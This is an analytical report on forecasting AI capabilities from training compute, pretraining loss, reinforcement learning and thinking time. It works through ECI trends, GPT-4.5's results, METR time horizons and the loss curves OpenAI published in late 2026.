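The predictions agree for a doubling of compute and differ by 26 points for a hundredfold increase. The published tests extend only two or three times beyond the data, compared with 80 to 200 times for the ladder method that Bhagia and colleagues used for base models. The published tests also measure the pass rate on problems similar to the training problems. Khatri and colleagues found a consistent upward trend on a separate maths competition, AIME 2024, but a forecaster still has to convert the pass rate into a score on whichever benchmark matters.

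Research on how to set up reinforcement learning runs is catching up with research on pretraining. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size, batch size and learning rate follow power laws in training compute. If these power laws hold for large runs, developers could use small experiments to choose the settings for large ones.

Early progress from reinforcement learning took unusually little compute, and that can't last. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours for this stage, only 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Using ten times as much would have raised total training compute by about a third. Another tenfold increase would have more than tripled that new total. Before extending a trend from this early period, a forecaster should check that the developer can pay for the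 next increase in compute.

### Whether better base models gain more

A lower pretraining loss should make reinforcement learning more productive, because a model learns only from problems on which its attempts have different outcomes. If all attempts at a problem fail, every advantage is zero. With 16 attempts, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 15% chance of at least one success, while a model that solves it 10% of the time has an 81% chance. The stronger model therefore gets useful feedback from many more problems.

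In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the relation using chess, where they could control the training data and check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then applied reinforcement learning on puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it got every move in the solution right. They compared 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

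Pretraining loss predicted the puzzle score after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster. Their gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the token count. Suppose one model starts at 30% and gains 5 points per tenfold increase, while a better-pretrained one starts at 34% and gains 7. After a hundredfold increase, the first scores 40% and the second 48%, so the gap has grown from 4 points to 8.

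The best split of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning depended on the budget. When the budget was small, nearly all of it was best used for pretraining, because extra reinforcement learning couldn't make up for weak pretraining. For a 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew.

Shen and colleagues then trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematical text and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints saved after 10 billion to 200 billion tokens. Again, checkpoints with more pretraining scored higher and improved faster, so the result is less likely to be specific to chess. But both experiments used small models whose pretraining text closely matched the later tasks. Springer and colleagues found that very long pretraining can make a small model worse after ordinary fine-tuning, so more pretraining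 may not help indefinitely.

Results from larger models are consistent with this. The updated survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that the mixture-of-experts model in Khatri and colleagues' study matched the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. The two models differed in design as well as size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of loss.

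If better base models gain more, a forecaster can't add a fixed correction to the score that loss predicts. Ivanov's formula adds the same yearly gain for every model whatever its loss, so it may underestimate models with a much lower loss than those in his sample. The best correction is one the developer has measured on its own most recent base model.

### Thinking time and repeated attempts

A developer can also raise a finished model's score by using more computation on each answer. On benchmarks that depend heavily on reasoning, scores often rise roughly with the logarithm of the amount of reasoning. A hundredfold increase commonly takes a model from about 20% to 80%, though some models level off well before that. Unlike training, this extra reasoning costs money each time someone uses the model, so forecasters should state how much reasoning they assume, which ECI does not hold constant.

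Repeated sampling has a simpler formula. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For a whole benchmark, the forecaster has to apply the formula to each problem and average the results, because problems that the model never solves don't benefit from more attempts. The average is an upper limit on the success rate users get, unless they have a way to identify a correct answer among the attempts. They can use a test suite for code, but nothing comparable exists for most essays or business plans.

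Gains from repeated attempts and from reinforcement learning overlap. If a model solves half the problems in a benchmark 20% of the time and never solves the rest, its single-attempt score is 10% and its pass@16 is 49%. If reinforcement learning then raises its success rate on the problems it can solve to 80%, its single-attempt score rises to 40%, but its pass@16 rises only to 50%. A forecaster who added the two gains would count much of the improvement twice.

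In chess, Shen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning consistently raised the score on one attempt, but for the larger models pass@16 stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. Compute spent on more pretraining often raised pass@16 more than the same compute spent on reinforcement learning. They also cite Yue and colleagues (2025), who found that base models match or beat their versions trained with reinforcement learning when both get enough attempts.

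Reinforcement learning can do more than make existing abilities more reliable. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened right moves that the chess models already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought out right moves that had been almost absent, though it also strengthened some wrong moves.

### Why the ECI trends steepened

Frontier models have improved faster since reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI found that frontier scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models emerged. In a separate analysis, it estimated that ECI scores rise by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others. It also cautions that the speedup may not extend to tasks that are hard to check, where reinforcement learning has the least feedback to learn from.

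In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in November 2026 that this acceleration came mainly from OpenAI. OpenAI's trend became about twice as steep in 2024, and its models then led for a while, so the frontier's trend was nearly the same as OpenAI's. Anthropic's trend did not change that year, but it became about twice as steep in late 2025. Because it had started out slightly steeper than OpenAI's, Anthropic caught up and took the lead.

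Each company therefore sped up once, and the frontier never reached four times its original pace. nostalgebraist suggests the simplest explanation is that the two companies began large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning at different times. Nobody credited AI coding assistants with the 2024 speedup, because they weren't good enough then, so they aren't needed to explain a similar speedup a year later.

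The rival explanation is that AI systems have sped up Anthropic's research. The main evidence for it is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on confidential access to the company. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before (range about 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

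Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how large a boost to research labour this explanation requires. Capability depends on training compute as well as on better methods, so doubling the overall pace of progress means finding better methods two to three times as fast. Testing methods takes both compute and labour. If these matter equally, the boost to labour has to be the square of the speedup in finding methods, or 4 to 9 times. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, she estimates about 10 times. Anthropic staff informally estimate a boost of about 12 times, which is consistent with her figure, but people's estimates of their own productivity are weak evidence. Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted report.

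Some evidence counts against reinforcement learning as the whole explanation. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, well before its trend steepened, so nostalgebraist's account works only if Anthropic took a long time after that to scale up the training. Anthropic's pretraining loss also fell faster in 2026, and reinforcement learning can't directly lower a base model's loss. But the faster progress in pretraining doesn't show that AI was responsible. Anthropic credited human research for the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview, its leading model in April 2026. Cotra's reading of METR's report is consistent with this, since it attributes the start of the speedup to a mixture of causes and credits AI mainly with sustaining it.

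The size of the change is uncertain too. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a one-off jump with Mythos, followed by a slope 1.6 to 1.7 times as steep as before, also fits the scores quite well. The error bars are wide enough that the pattern could even be noise. The post also quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That makes a simple increase in spending an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a shift of existing compute towards reinforcement learning, or better reinforcement learning methods.

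The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If reinforcement learning caused both speedups, the trends should stay roughly straight at their new slopes, and might flatten once developers can no longer increase its share of compute. dprkay suspects this share is already too high to double again. If AI assistance is the main cause, progress should keep accelerating as assistants improve, and OpenAI's trend should steepen a second time because its researchers use capable AI systems too.

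## How much capability past compute increases bought

A forecaster can also look directly at how much more capable models became each time developers used more training compute, instead of predicting from loss. Those gains include the effects of post-training and thinking time, which a loss curve leaves out, but this also makes it hard to tell how much of each gain came from the added training compute.

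### From GPT-2 to GPT-5

Up to GPT-4, each whole-number GPT model used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). All the compute figures below are estimates, and GPT-2's is GPT-3's divided by 100. Time horizons are for a 50% success rate, and AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

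| Model | Training compute | Multiple over predecessor | Time horizon | Other score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 3 × 10^21 | – | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10^23 | 100 | – | MMLU 43.9% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 | 65 | 4 minutes | MMLU 86.4% |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 2 × 10^26 | 10 | – | AECI 137 |
| o3 (2025) | Under 6 × 10^25 | Under 3 times GPT-4 | 1 hour 32 minutes | ECI 147 |
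| GPT-5 (2025) | Less than GPT-4.5 | Under 1 | 2 hours 17 minutes | ECI 150 |

*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives GPT-2's time horizon, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists those of o3 and GPT-5. METR measured GPT-2 only on an older set of tasks, so its horizon is less comparable with the rest.

GPT-3's training compute is the best established, because OpenAI published the model's parameter and training token counts. Estimates for GPT-4 rely on leaks. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, an analysis of GPT-4.5, calculates GPT-4's compute in two ways. According to one report, GPT-4 had 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion training tokens, which gives 2.2 × 10^25 operations by the rule C = 6ND. According to another, it was trained on 25,000 A100 chips for three months at 33% of their top speed, which gives 2.0 × 10^25. The close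 agreement is reassuring, but both estimates would be wrong if the leaked figures are wrong.

Epoch AI has better evidence about the chips used to train GPT-4.5 than about the number of operations. It estimates that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second. If the chips ran at a third of that speed, training took between 1.0 × 10^26 and 4.8 × 10^26 operations, or 5 to 24 times GPT-4's compute. The usual estimate of 10 times is therefore reasonable but could be off by a factor of two in either direction.

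From GPT-2 to GPT-4, compute rose about 6,500-fold and the time horizon 120-fold, so each tenfold increase in compute came with a horizon about 3.5 times as long. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon grew another 34-fold while compute rose less than tenfold, so more compute in the final training run can't explain most of that gain.

Compute stopped rising a hundredfold at a time partly because of the number of chips required. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an Epoch AI researcher's estimate that a training run of 10^27 operations, about 50 times as many as GPT-4's, would take at least 200,000 chips, at a time when OpenAI had around 500,000 for all its work.

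### GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 is the nearest thing to a public test of more pretraining alone. OpenAI released it in February 2025 without training it to reason at length. These are scores from OpenAI's launch announcement, with GPT-4o, the company's standard model at the time, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
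| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| MMMLU (MMLU in 14 languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |

From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, factual knowledge, maths and science improved a lot, and coding improved less. The gain on MMMLU was small partly because GPT-4o had less room to improve there. o3-mini did far better than GPT-4.5 on maths and coding at about a fiftieth of the price, but it had much less factual knowledge. More pretraining seems to have been a good way to add knowledge but an inefficient way to add problem-solving ability.

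Many people judged GPT-4.5 a failure. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes, calls the model "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws". It lists the prices as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, which were 15 times and 10 times GPT-4o's. About six weeks after the release, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model.

*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* argues that GPT-4.5 disappointed people because they made the wrong comparison. GPT-4 came soon after GPT-3.5, so users saw the whole improvement at once. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, several versions of GPT-4o, and its first reasoning models, so users had already seen much of the gain over GPT-4.

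In the analysis, GPT-4.5's benchmark scores were at or above the level predicted from its compute. The prediction came from extending the trend in scores across eight text-only Llama 3 models, which had 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released all eight within eight months in 2024, so methods had little time to improve and differences between the models should mostly reflect compute.

This is good evidence that pretraining was still working, but the test is lenient. GPT-4.5 used newer methods than Llama 3. Meta also made the smallest Llama 3 models partly by shrinking larger ones and training the shrunken models on the larger models' outputs. That makes the small models better than their compute would suggest, which flattens the trend and lowers the score GPT-4.5 had to reach.

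Anthropic's figures from late 2026 also support the more favorable judgment of GPT-4.5. Its AECI score was 10 points above GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was at least about as good as the original GPT-4, so the gain over GPT-4 was probably 10 points or more. But o1 scored 5.5 points higher than GPT-4.5 with only GPT-4o's pretraining loss, so OpenAI gained more from training a model to reason than from multiplying GPT-4's compute by ten.

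### Estimating the gain from a tenfold increase

With scores and compute for many models, a forecaster can fit a line:

score = a + b × log₁₀(C)

Here C is training compute and b is the gain from each tenfold increase. A straight line works for an index such as ECI, which has no maximum. For a percentage score, an S-shaped curve is better because it keeps predictions between the guessing rate and 100%.

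In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI tested how well such fits predict. He fitted curves to models trained with less compute and extrapolated across a tenfold increase. The average error was 6 percentage points for the overall score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and 18 points for individual tasks from the larger BIG-Bench collection. Compute is therefore a useful guide to average ability, but often a poor guide to performance on a single task.

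These errors are much larger than the ones developers get from their own small models, because public models differ in data, methods and design. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) allowed for these differences by looking for a few underlying abilities that would explain the benchmark scores of public models from many families. One general ability explained about 80% of the variation between models, and three together explained about 97%.

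Within a family, such as Llama 2, each underlying ability rose in proportion to the logarithm of compute:

ability = a_f + b_f × log(C)

The subscript f means that each family has its own constants. The same compute can therefore produce different levels of ability in two families, but models with the same level of ability get similar benchmark scores. Ruan and colleagues used these abilities to predict performance on tasks where ability had seemed to appear suddenly, and to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from simpler tests. The method needs either benchmark scores for the new model or earlier models from its family, so a forecaster who knows only the compute of a model from a new developer can't work out the constants.

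ECI measures something close to Ruan's general ability. Ho and colleagues built the scale without using compute or release dates, so researchers can compare it with both. They used it to estimate how quickly methods had become more efficient, and their rates were higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. Any such estimate depends on how much of the rise in ECI is attributed to compute.

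### Separating compute from everything else

Compute, training methods and post-training all improved over the same years, so a simple fit credits compute with gains that the others caused. Suppose the true relation is

score = a + b × log₁₀(C) + c × t

where t is time in years and c is the yearly gain from everything except compute. If compute grows steadily, log₁₀(C) rises by a fixed amount g each year. A fit that leaves out time then gives

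apparent gain per tenfold increase = b + c/g

Epoch AI estimates that the compute of the largest training runs grew about 5 times a year, so g is 0.70. Dividing the non-reasoning trend of 6 ECI points a year by 0.70 gives an apparent gain of 8.6 points per tenfold increase in compute.

If better methods also cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 4 each year, as *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* assumes, they added 0.60 a year on the logarithmic scale, and effective compute grew by 1.30 a year in total. A tenfold increase in compute alone would then add 6/1.30, or 4.6 points. If the factor was 10, Epoch AI's central estimate for all gains in efficiency, it would add 3.5 points.

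The figure for GPT-4.5 is similar. OpenAI released it two years after GPT-4, so at the same rate of 4 times a year, better methods were worth 16 times the compute. Physical compute also grew tenfold, so effective compute grew 160-fold. Spread over this increase, the 10-point gain comes to 4.5 points for each factor of ten. The agreement between the two figures lends them some support, but less than it would if both calculations didn't use the same guess about methods.

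Dividing capability gains by compute growth gives absurd results for reasoning models, because their gains came mostly from post-training and longer thinking. Their best ECI score rose by 14 points a year. But according to Epoch AI's post on GPT-5, most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Compute therefore grew by less than 0.19 orders of magnitude a year, so a fit without a time term would imply a gain of more than 70 points per tenfold increase in compute.

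According to Epoch AI, until 2024 developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. It estimates that reasoning methods let a developer cut pretraining compute by about ten times without losing performance. In its illustration, a developer using these methods could spend $20 million on pretraining instead of $200 million, keep post-training at $2 million, and get an equally capable model. OpenAI could therefore make GPT-5 better than GPT-4.5 on many tasks with a smaller final training run. Epoch AI thinks competition left OpenAI too little time to apply the new methods at GPT-4.5's scale.

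Adding a time term to the fit helps only if compute and time vary separately. If every model in a series is both newer and larger than the last, a large b can't be distinguished from a large c. It is better to compare models of different sizes that one developer released at about the same time, as with Llama 3, or to include many small recent models alongside large old ones. Even then, no fit can cleanly separate the effect of compute from that of a method that helps mainly at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which mixture-of-experts reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and 4 at 10^25. The extra saving requires both the method and the compute.

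The compute figures cover only the final training run, so they leave out the compute used for experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute, including experiments, in 2024 and projected $9 billion for 2025. Developers may also use a large model to write training text for a small one, and there is no agreed rule for how much of the large model's compute to count.

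### Choosing a yardstick

The same improvement can look large or small depending on the unit, and percentage points are a poor unit for comparing progress in different years. GPT-4 scored 42.5 percentage points higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, but no later model could gain more than 13.6 points over GPT-4, however much better it was, because the score can't exceed 100%.

ECI avoids this ceiling. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but this doesn't show how useful ten points are. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, 24 points above GPT-5. That gap is as large as the one between GPT-5 and a model scoring 126. In November 2026, Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology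 to use a Bayesian model*), so a forecaster should take all scores from the same edition of the index.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also includes METR's own index, MCI. The rest of the update's title describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. To compare a gain in points on MCI with one on ECI, a forecaster would first need to see how the same models score on both.

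Time horizons are measured in a more familiar unit but are easy to misread. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes a skilled person who is new to the project, not how long the model works. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

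A tenfold increase in horizon doesn't always require the same improvement in ability. METR's standard method assumes that the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), fall in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a flexible curve in place of the line:

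ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is human time in minutes, α is the ability of the AI system, β sets how much difficulty matters, and f converts human time into difficulty. The curve of f was close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task was hardly more difficult for an AI system than a 3-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

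The new curve also predicted success on unseen groups of tasks better than METR's straight line did, on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures. GPT-4's horizon of 4 minutes lies in the flat region, so part of the later 34-fold rise to GPT-5 required little gain in ability. The abilities (α) from the reanalysis, once rescaled, were almost identical to the horizons from the straight-line method. METR's chart may therefore track growing ability well even where the times on its axis are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian warn that longer tasks could bring new flat or steep stretches in the curve.

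The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. In May 2026, before it added longer tasks, METR also described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

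The choice of tasks matters even more. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used ECI scores to estimate that the best models of September 2026 had a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That was 133 times OpenAI's own estimate of about 12 minutes, which was based on its internal research work. When Naam compared estimates for the same models, the gap was still 33-fold. METR's tasks are self-contained and graded by a program, while real research depends on earlier conversations and unwritten standards. Some real requests may also be impossible, which would lower the internal figure. Forecasting benchmark horizons is therefore different from forecasting how much work a company can hand over to models.

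### Logarithmic gains and diminishing returns

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Three Observations* (February 2025) that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. He presented this as good news, since developers could keep getting predictable improvements by spending more. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), read the same kind of curve as evidence of very poor returns. Under the compute law from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, loss falls as C^−0.050, where C is compute, so halving the loss takes 2^20 (about a million) times as much compute.

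That law has no irreducible loss, so the million-fold figure is too high. Under the Chinchilla refit, halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times the compute. Ord's main point doesn't depend on the exact figure. If every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, each point takes more compute than the last.

Altman and Ord agree about the shape of the curve and differ over what a point is worth. If ten times the compute adds b points, and 5 points double the time horizon, as they roughly did when ECI launched, then

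time horizon ∝ C^(0.06 × b)

With b at 4.6, the horizon grows as C^0.28, so ten times the compute makes it about 1.9 times as long. A logarithmic gain in points corresponds to a power law in task length, which looks much more impressive on a chart. But the exponent is well below one, so task length grows more slowly than compute. It would keep pace only if each tenfold increase in compute added at least 16.6 points, and neither GPT-4.5's results nor the trend for non-reasoning models suggests that compute alone adds that much.

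More compute can be worth paying for even when returns are diminishing. If partial work has no value, a model that finishes an eight-hour task may be worth far more than twice as much as one that stops at four hours. The curves measure ability and cost but not the value of the work, so they can't show whether the next tenfold increase in compute is a good investment.

### A forecast for ten times the compute

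Suppose a developer has a model with a time horizon of 4 hours and a score of 50% on a benchmark, and plans to train its successor with ten times the compute. The benchmark has a slope of 0.1 in Epoch AI's formula, between the slopes of WeirdML and ARC-AGI.

| Forecast | ECI gain | Benchmark score | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.6 points | 61% | 7.6 hours |
| Middle | 8.6 points | 70% | 13 hours |
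| High | 20 points | 88% | 64 hours |

The low forecast assumes that only compute changes. It uses the trend for non-reasoning models, adjusted on the assumption that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability fourfold each year. If methods cut it by more than that, the gain from compute would be even smaller.

The middle forecast assumes that training methods keep improving at their old pace while compute grows. If compute grows 5 times a year, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months, and the non-reasoning trend rises 8.6 points in that time. GPT-4.5's gain of about 10 points is close to this. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, however, compute grew only about 3.2 times a year. At that pace, a tenfold increase would take longer, so methods would have more time to improve and the middle forecast would be 12 points. The low forecast would rise only to about 5.5.

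The high forecast assumes that post-training and thinking time also keep improving as they have since the first reasoning models, so it applies the trend since then, 14 points a year, to the same 17 months. Less than a quarter of the gain would come from the extra compute. In 2025, Epoch AI expected the rapid growth of post-training compute to last little more than a year, because post-training would soon take up a large share of total compute. Progress has not slowed so far. The rise from GPT-5's score of 150 to Claude Fable 5.2's 174 took 15 months, and at that pace the gain over 17 months would be about 27 points.

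The low forecast is the right one to use when deciding whether to buy more compute, since the other improvements might happen anyway. A figure between the middle and high forecasts is more realistic for predicting what the developer will release in 17 months. The benchmark scores need a wide margin of error in every case, because Owen's predictions for individual tasks were off by an average of 18 points over the same tenfold increase in compute.

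## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's published loss curves show

Until November 2026, outsiders could test forecasts of capability from loss only on open models or models they trained themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic then published the first figures showing frontier models' losses alongside their capabilities.

### Losses and abilities at OpenAI

Pachocki gave the losses of 13 base models, all measured on the same held-out code from OpenAI's codebase. His chart runs from GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, to an unreleased internal model from November 2026. In the table, the MMLU scores come from the GPT-4 report and the other abilities from Pachocki's post.

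| Loss | Model | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 70% on MMLU |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 | 86% on MMLU |
| Below 0.8 | Models from 2026 | Strong cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | A model at GPT-6.2 Astra's level | Solving open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Future models | Further "transformative capabilities", which he does not name |

From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the probability that OpenAI's models typically gave the right next token rose only from 40% to 47%. Over the same period, the models went from failing a third of HumanEval's short programming exercises to producing new mathematics.

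Along with lower loss, large improvements in post-training and thinking time raised capabilities. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-5 came out between them, and its time horizon was 34 times as long as GPT-4's. Models with a loss of about 0.9 therefore had very different abilities in 2023 and 2025.

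Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. A single attempt by the same model would probably have failed, so reaching a loss of 0.76 does not by itself mean a model can solve such problems.

Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI had only a small amount of held-out code to test on, which makes small differences between models less certain. He also acknowledges that the chart leaves out the gains from reasoning, because writing out a chain of thought doesn't lower a model's loss. He writes that he doesn't know which abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes that passage in full.

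### What the fall is worth in compute

OpenAI did not publish the compute behind each model. Raschka wrote that he would love to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would let outsiders fit a scaling law. Without it, they can only make a rough conversion from the fall in reducible loss:

compute multiplier = [(old loss − E)/(new loss − E)]^6.5

The power of 6.5 comes from Chinchilla's published constants, so it describes DeepMind's models and text, not OpenAI's models and code. Chinchilla's irreducible loss (E) of 1.69 can't be used here because every loss on OpenAI's chart is lower, so E has to be guessed. If E is 0.50, reducible loss fell from 0.41 for GPT-4 to 0.26 for GPT-6.2 Astra, a ratio of 1.58. Raising 1.58 to the power of 6.5 gives a multiplier of about 19.

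The table repeats the calculation for three values of E. The last column covers the next step, from GPT-6.2 Astra to the middle of the range where Pachocki expects new abilities.

| Irreducible loss, E | GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra (0.91 to 0.76) | Next step (0.76 to 0.69) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 6 times | 3 times |
| 0.50 | 19 times | 8 times |
| 0.65 | 270 times | 720 times |

These are multiples of effective compute, so they include gains from better data and methods as well as more computation. Over the 44 months between the two models, the low figure works out to about 1.6 times a year and the high one to about 4.6 times. Estimates of progress in methods alone mostly start at about 3 times a year, which makes the high figure look more realistic. The next 0.07 nats would take a multiplier more than twice as large as the previous 0.15 did if E is 0.65, but only half as large if E is 0.30.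 The published losses fit both values, so they can't show whether OpenAI's next step will take a small or an enormous increase in effective compute.

GPT-4.5's loss suggests that the borrowed exponent is wrong for OpenAI's models. OpenAI used roughly ten times as much compute for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4, and the loss fell from 0.91 to 0.876. E has to be below 0.732, the loss of the unreleased internal model. For any such value, the formula implies that this drop should take at most four times as much compute. Loss on code may respond to compute more slowly than the formula assumes, OpenAI may have trained GPT-4.5 inefficiently, or a change of tokenizer may hide part of the improvement.

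### The break in early 2026

Cotra and Denain, writing for METR with Tom Cunningham, fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's losses over time, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios between four and ten. The range is wide partly because the earlier slope is small. An earlier slope of 0.016 nats a year would make the ratio about ten, and a slope of 0.039 would make it four.

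Loss also fell less evenly before 2026 than the straight line shows. It fell by about 0.08 nats between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then by less than 0.01 over the two years from GPT-4 to o3. The slowdown after GPT-4 therefore needs explaining as much as the later fall does.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers one explanation for both. gw, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, considers it basically common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a base model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then OpenAI also had far more computing power than its last successful pretraining run had used. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the research it had stored up, and then trained several larger models in quick succession. gw estimates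 that five or six months separated Spud from the pretraining behind GPT-6.2 Astra. The largest training runs usually take three or four months, so there was enough time.

The size of the drop in loss is also plausible. GPT-5.5, released in 2026, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5. Reducing the loss from that level to GPT-6.2 Astra's is equivalent to using about 11 times the compute if E is 0.50, or about 100 times if E is 0.65. If methods improve fourfold a year, two years of accumulated research would provide a factor of 16, and larger training runs could account for any remainder.

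gw calls this account the null hypothesis to beat, does not claim that it is certainly true, and criticises METR for leaving it out. A loss curve can't settle the matter, because a better method lowers the loss by the same amount whether people or AI systems discovered it. The next year should give better evidence. A backlog of research runs out, so on gw's account the fall should slow down once OpenAI has used it up. If AI systems are speeding up OpenAI's pretraining research, the fall could continue or get faster. Pachocki expects more of it, writing that a similar "avalanche" of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

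The two slopes give very different dates for the range he is watching. If loss fell by 0.156 nats a year from the internal model's 0.732 in November 2026, it would reach 0.70 in two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the earlier pace of 0.022 nats a year, it would take about a year and a half to reach 0.70 and almost two and a half years to reach 0.68.

### Whether the break is an artifact

Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve could result from how OpenAI measured it. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase describes this as unlikely but possible, given how little held-out code there was. Ord is concerned, for example, that recent models train on more code than earlier ones did. Loss on code would then fall faster than loss on other text, and the chart would exaggerate the improvement in general ability.

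Ivanov's comparison of open-weight models suggests that this matters little, since measuring loss on code gave much the same result as measuring it on other text. But his 19 models came from other developers, and OpenAI may have changed its mixture of training text more than those developers did. Publishing the same 13 models' losses on ordinary prose would test this directly.

A change of tokenizer could also cause error. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, and OpenAI switched to o200k with GPT-4o. If OpenAI did not correct for the switch, the losses before and after it are in different units. If the new tokens are 5% longer on OpenAI's code, for example, GPT-4's loss would be about 0.96 in the new units, and GPT-4o's 0.904 would be an improvement of 0.05 nats instead of less than 0.01. The middle estimate in the compute table would also double, from 19 times to about 38.

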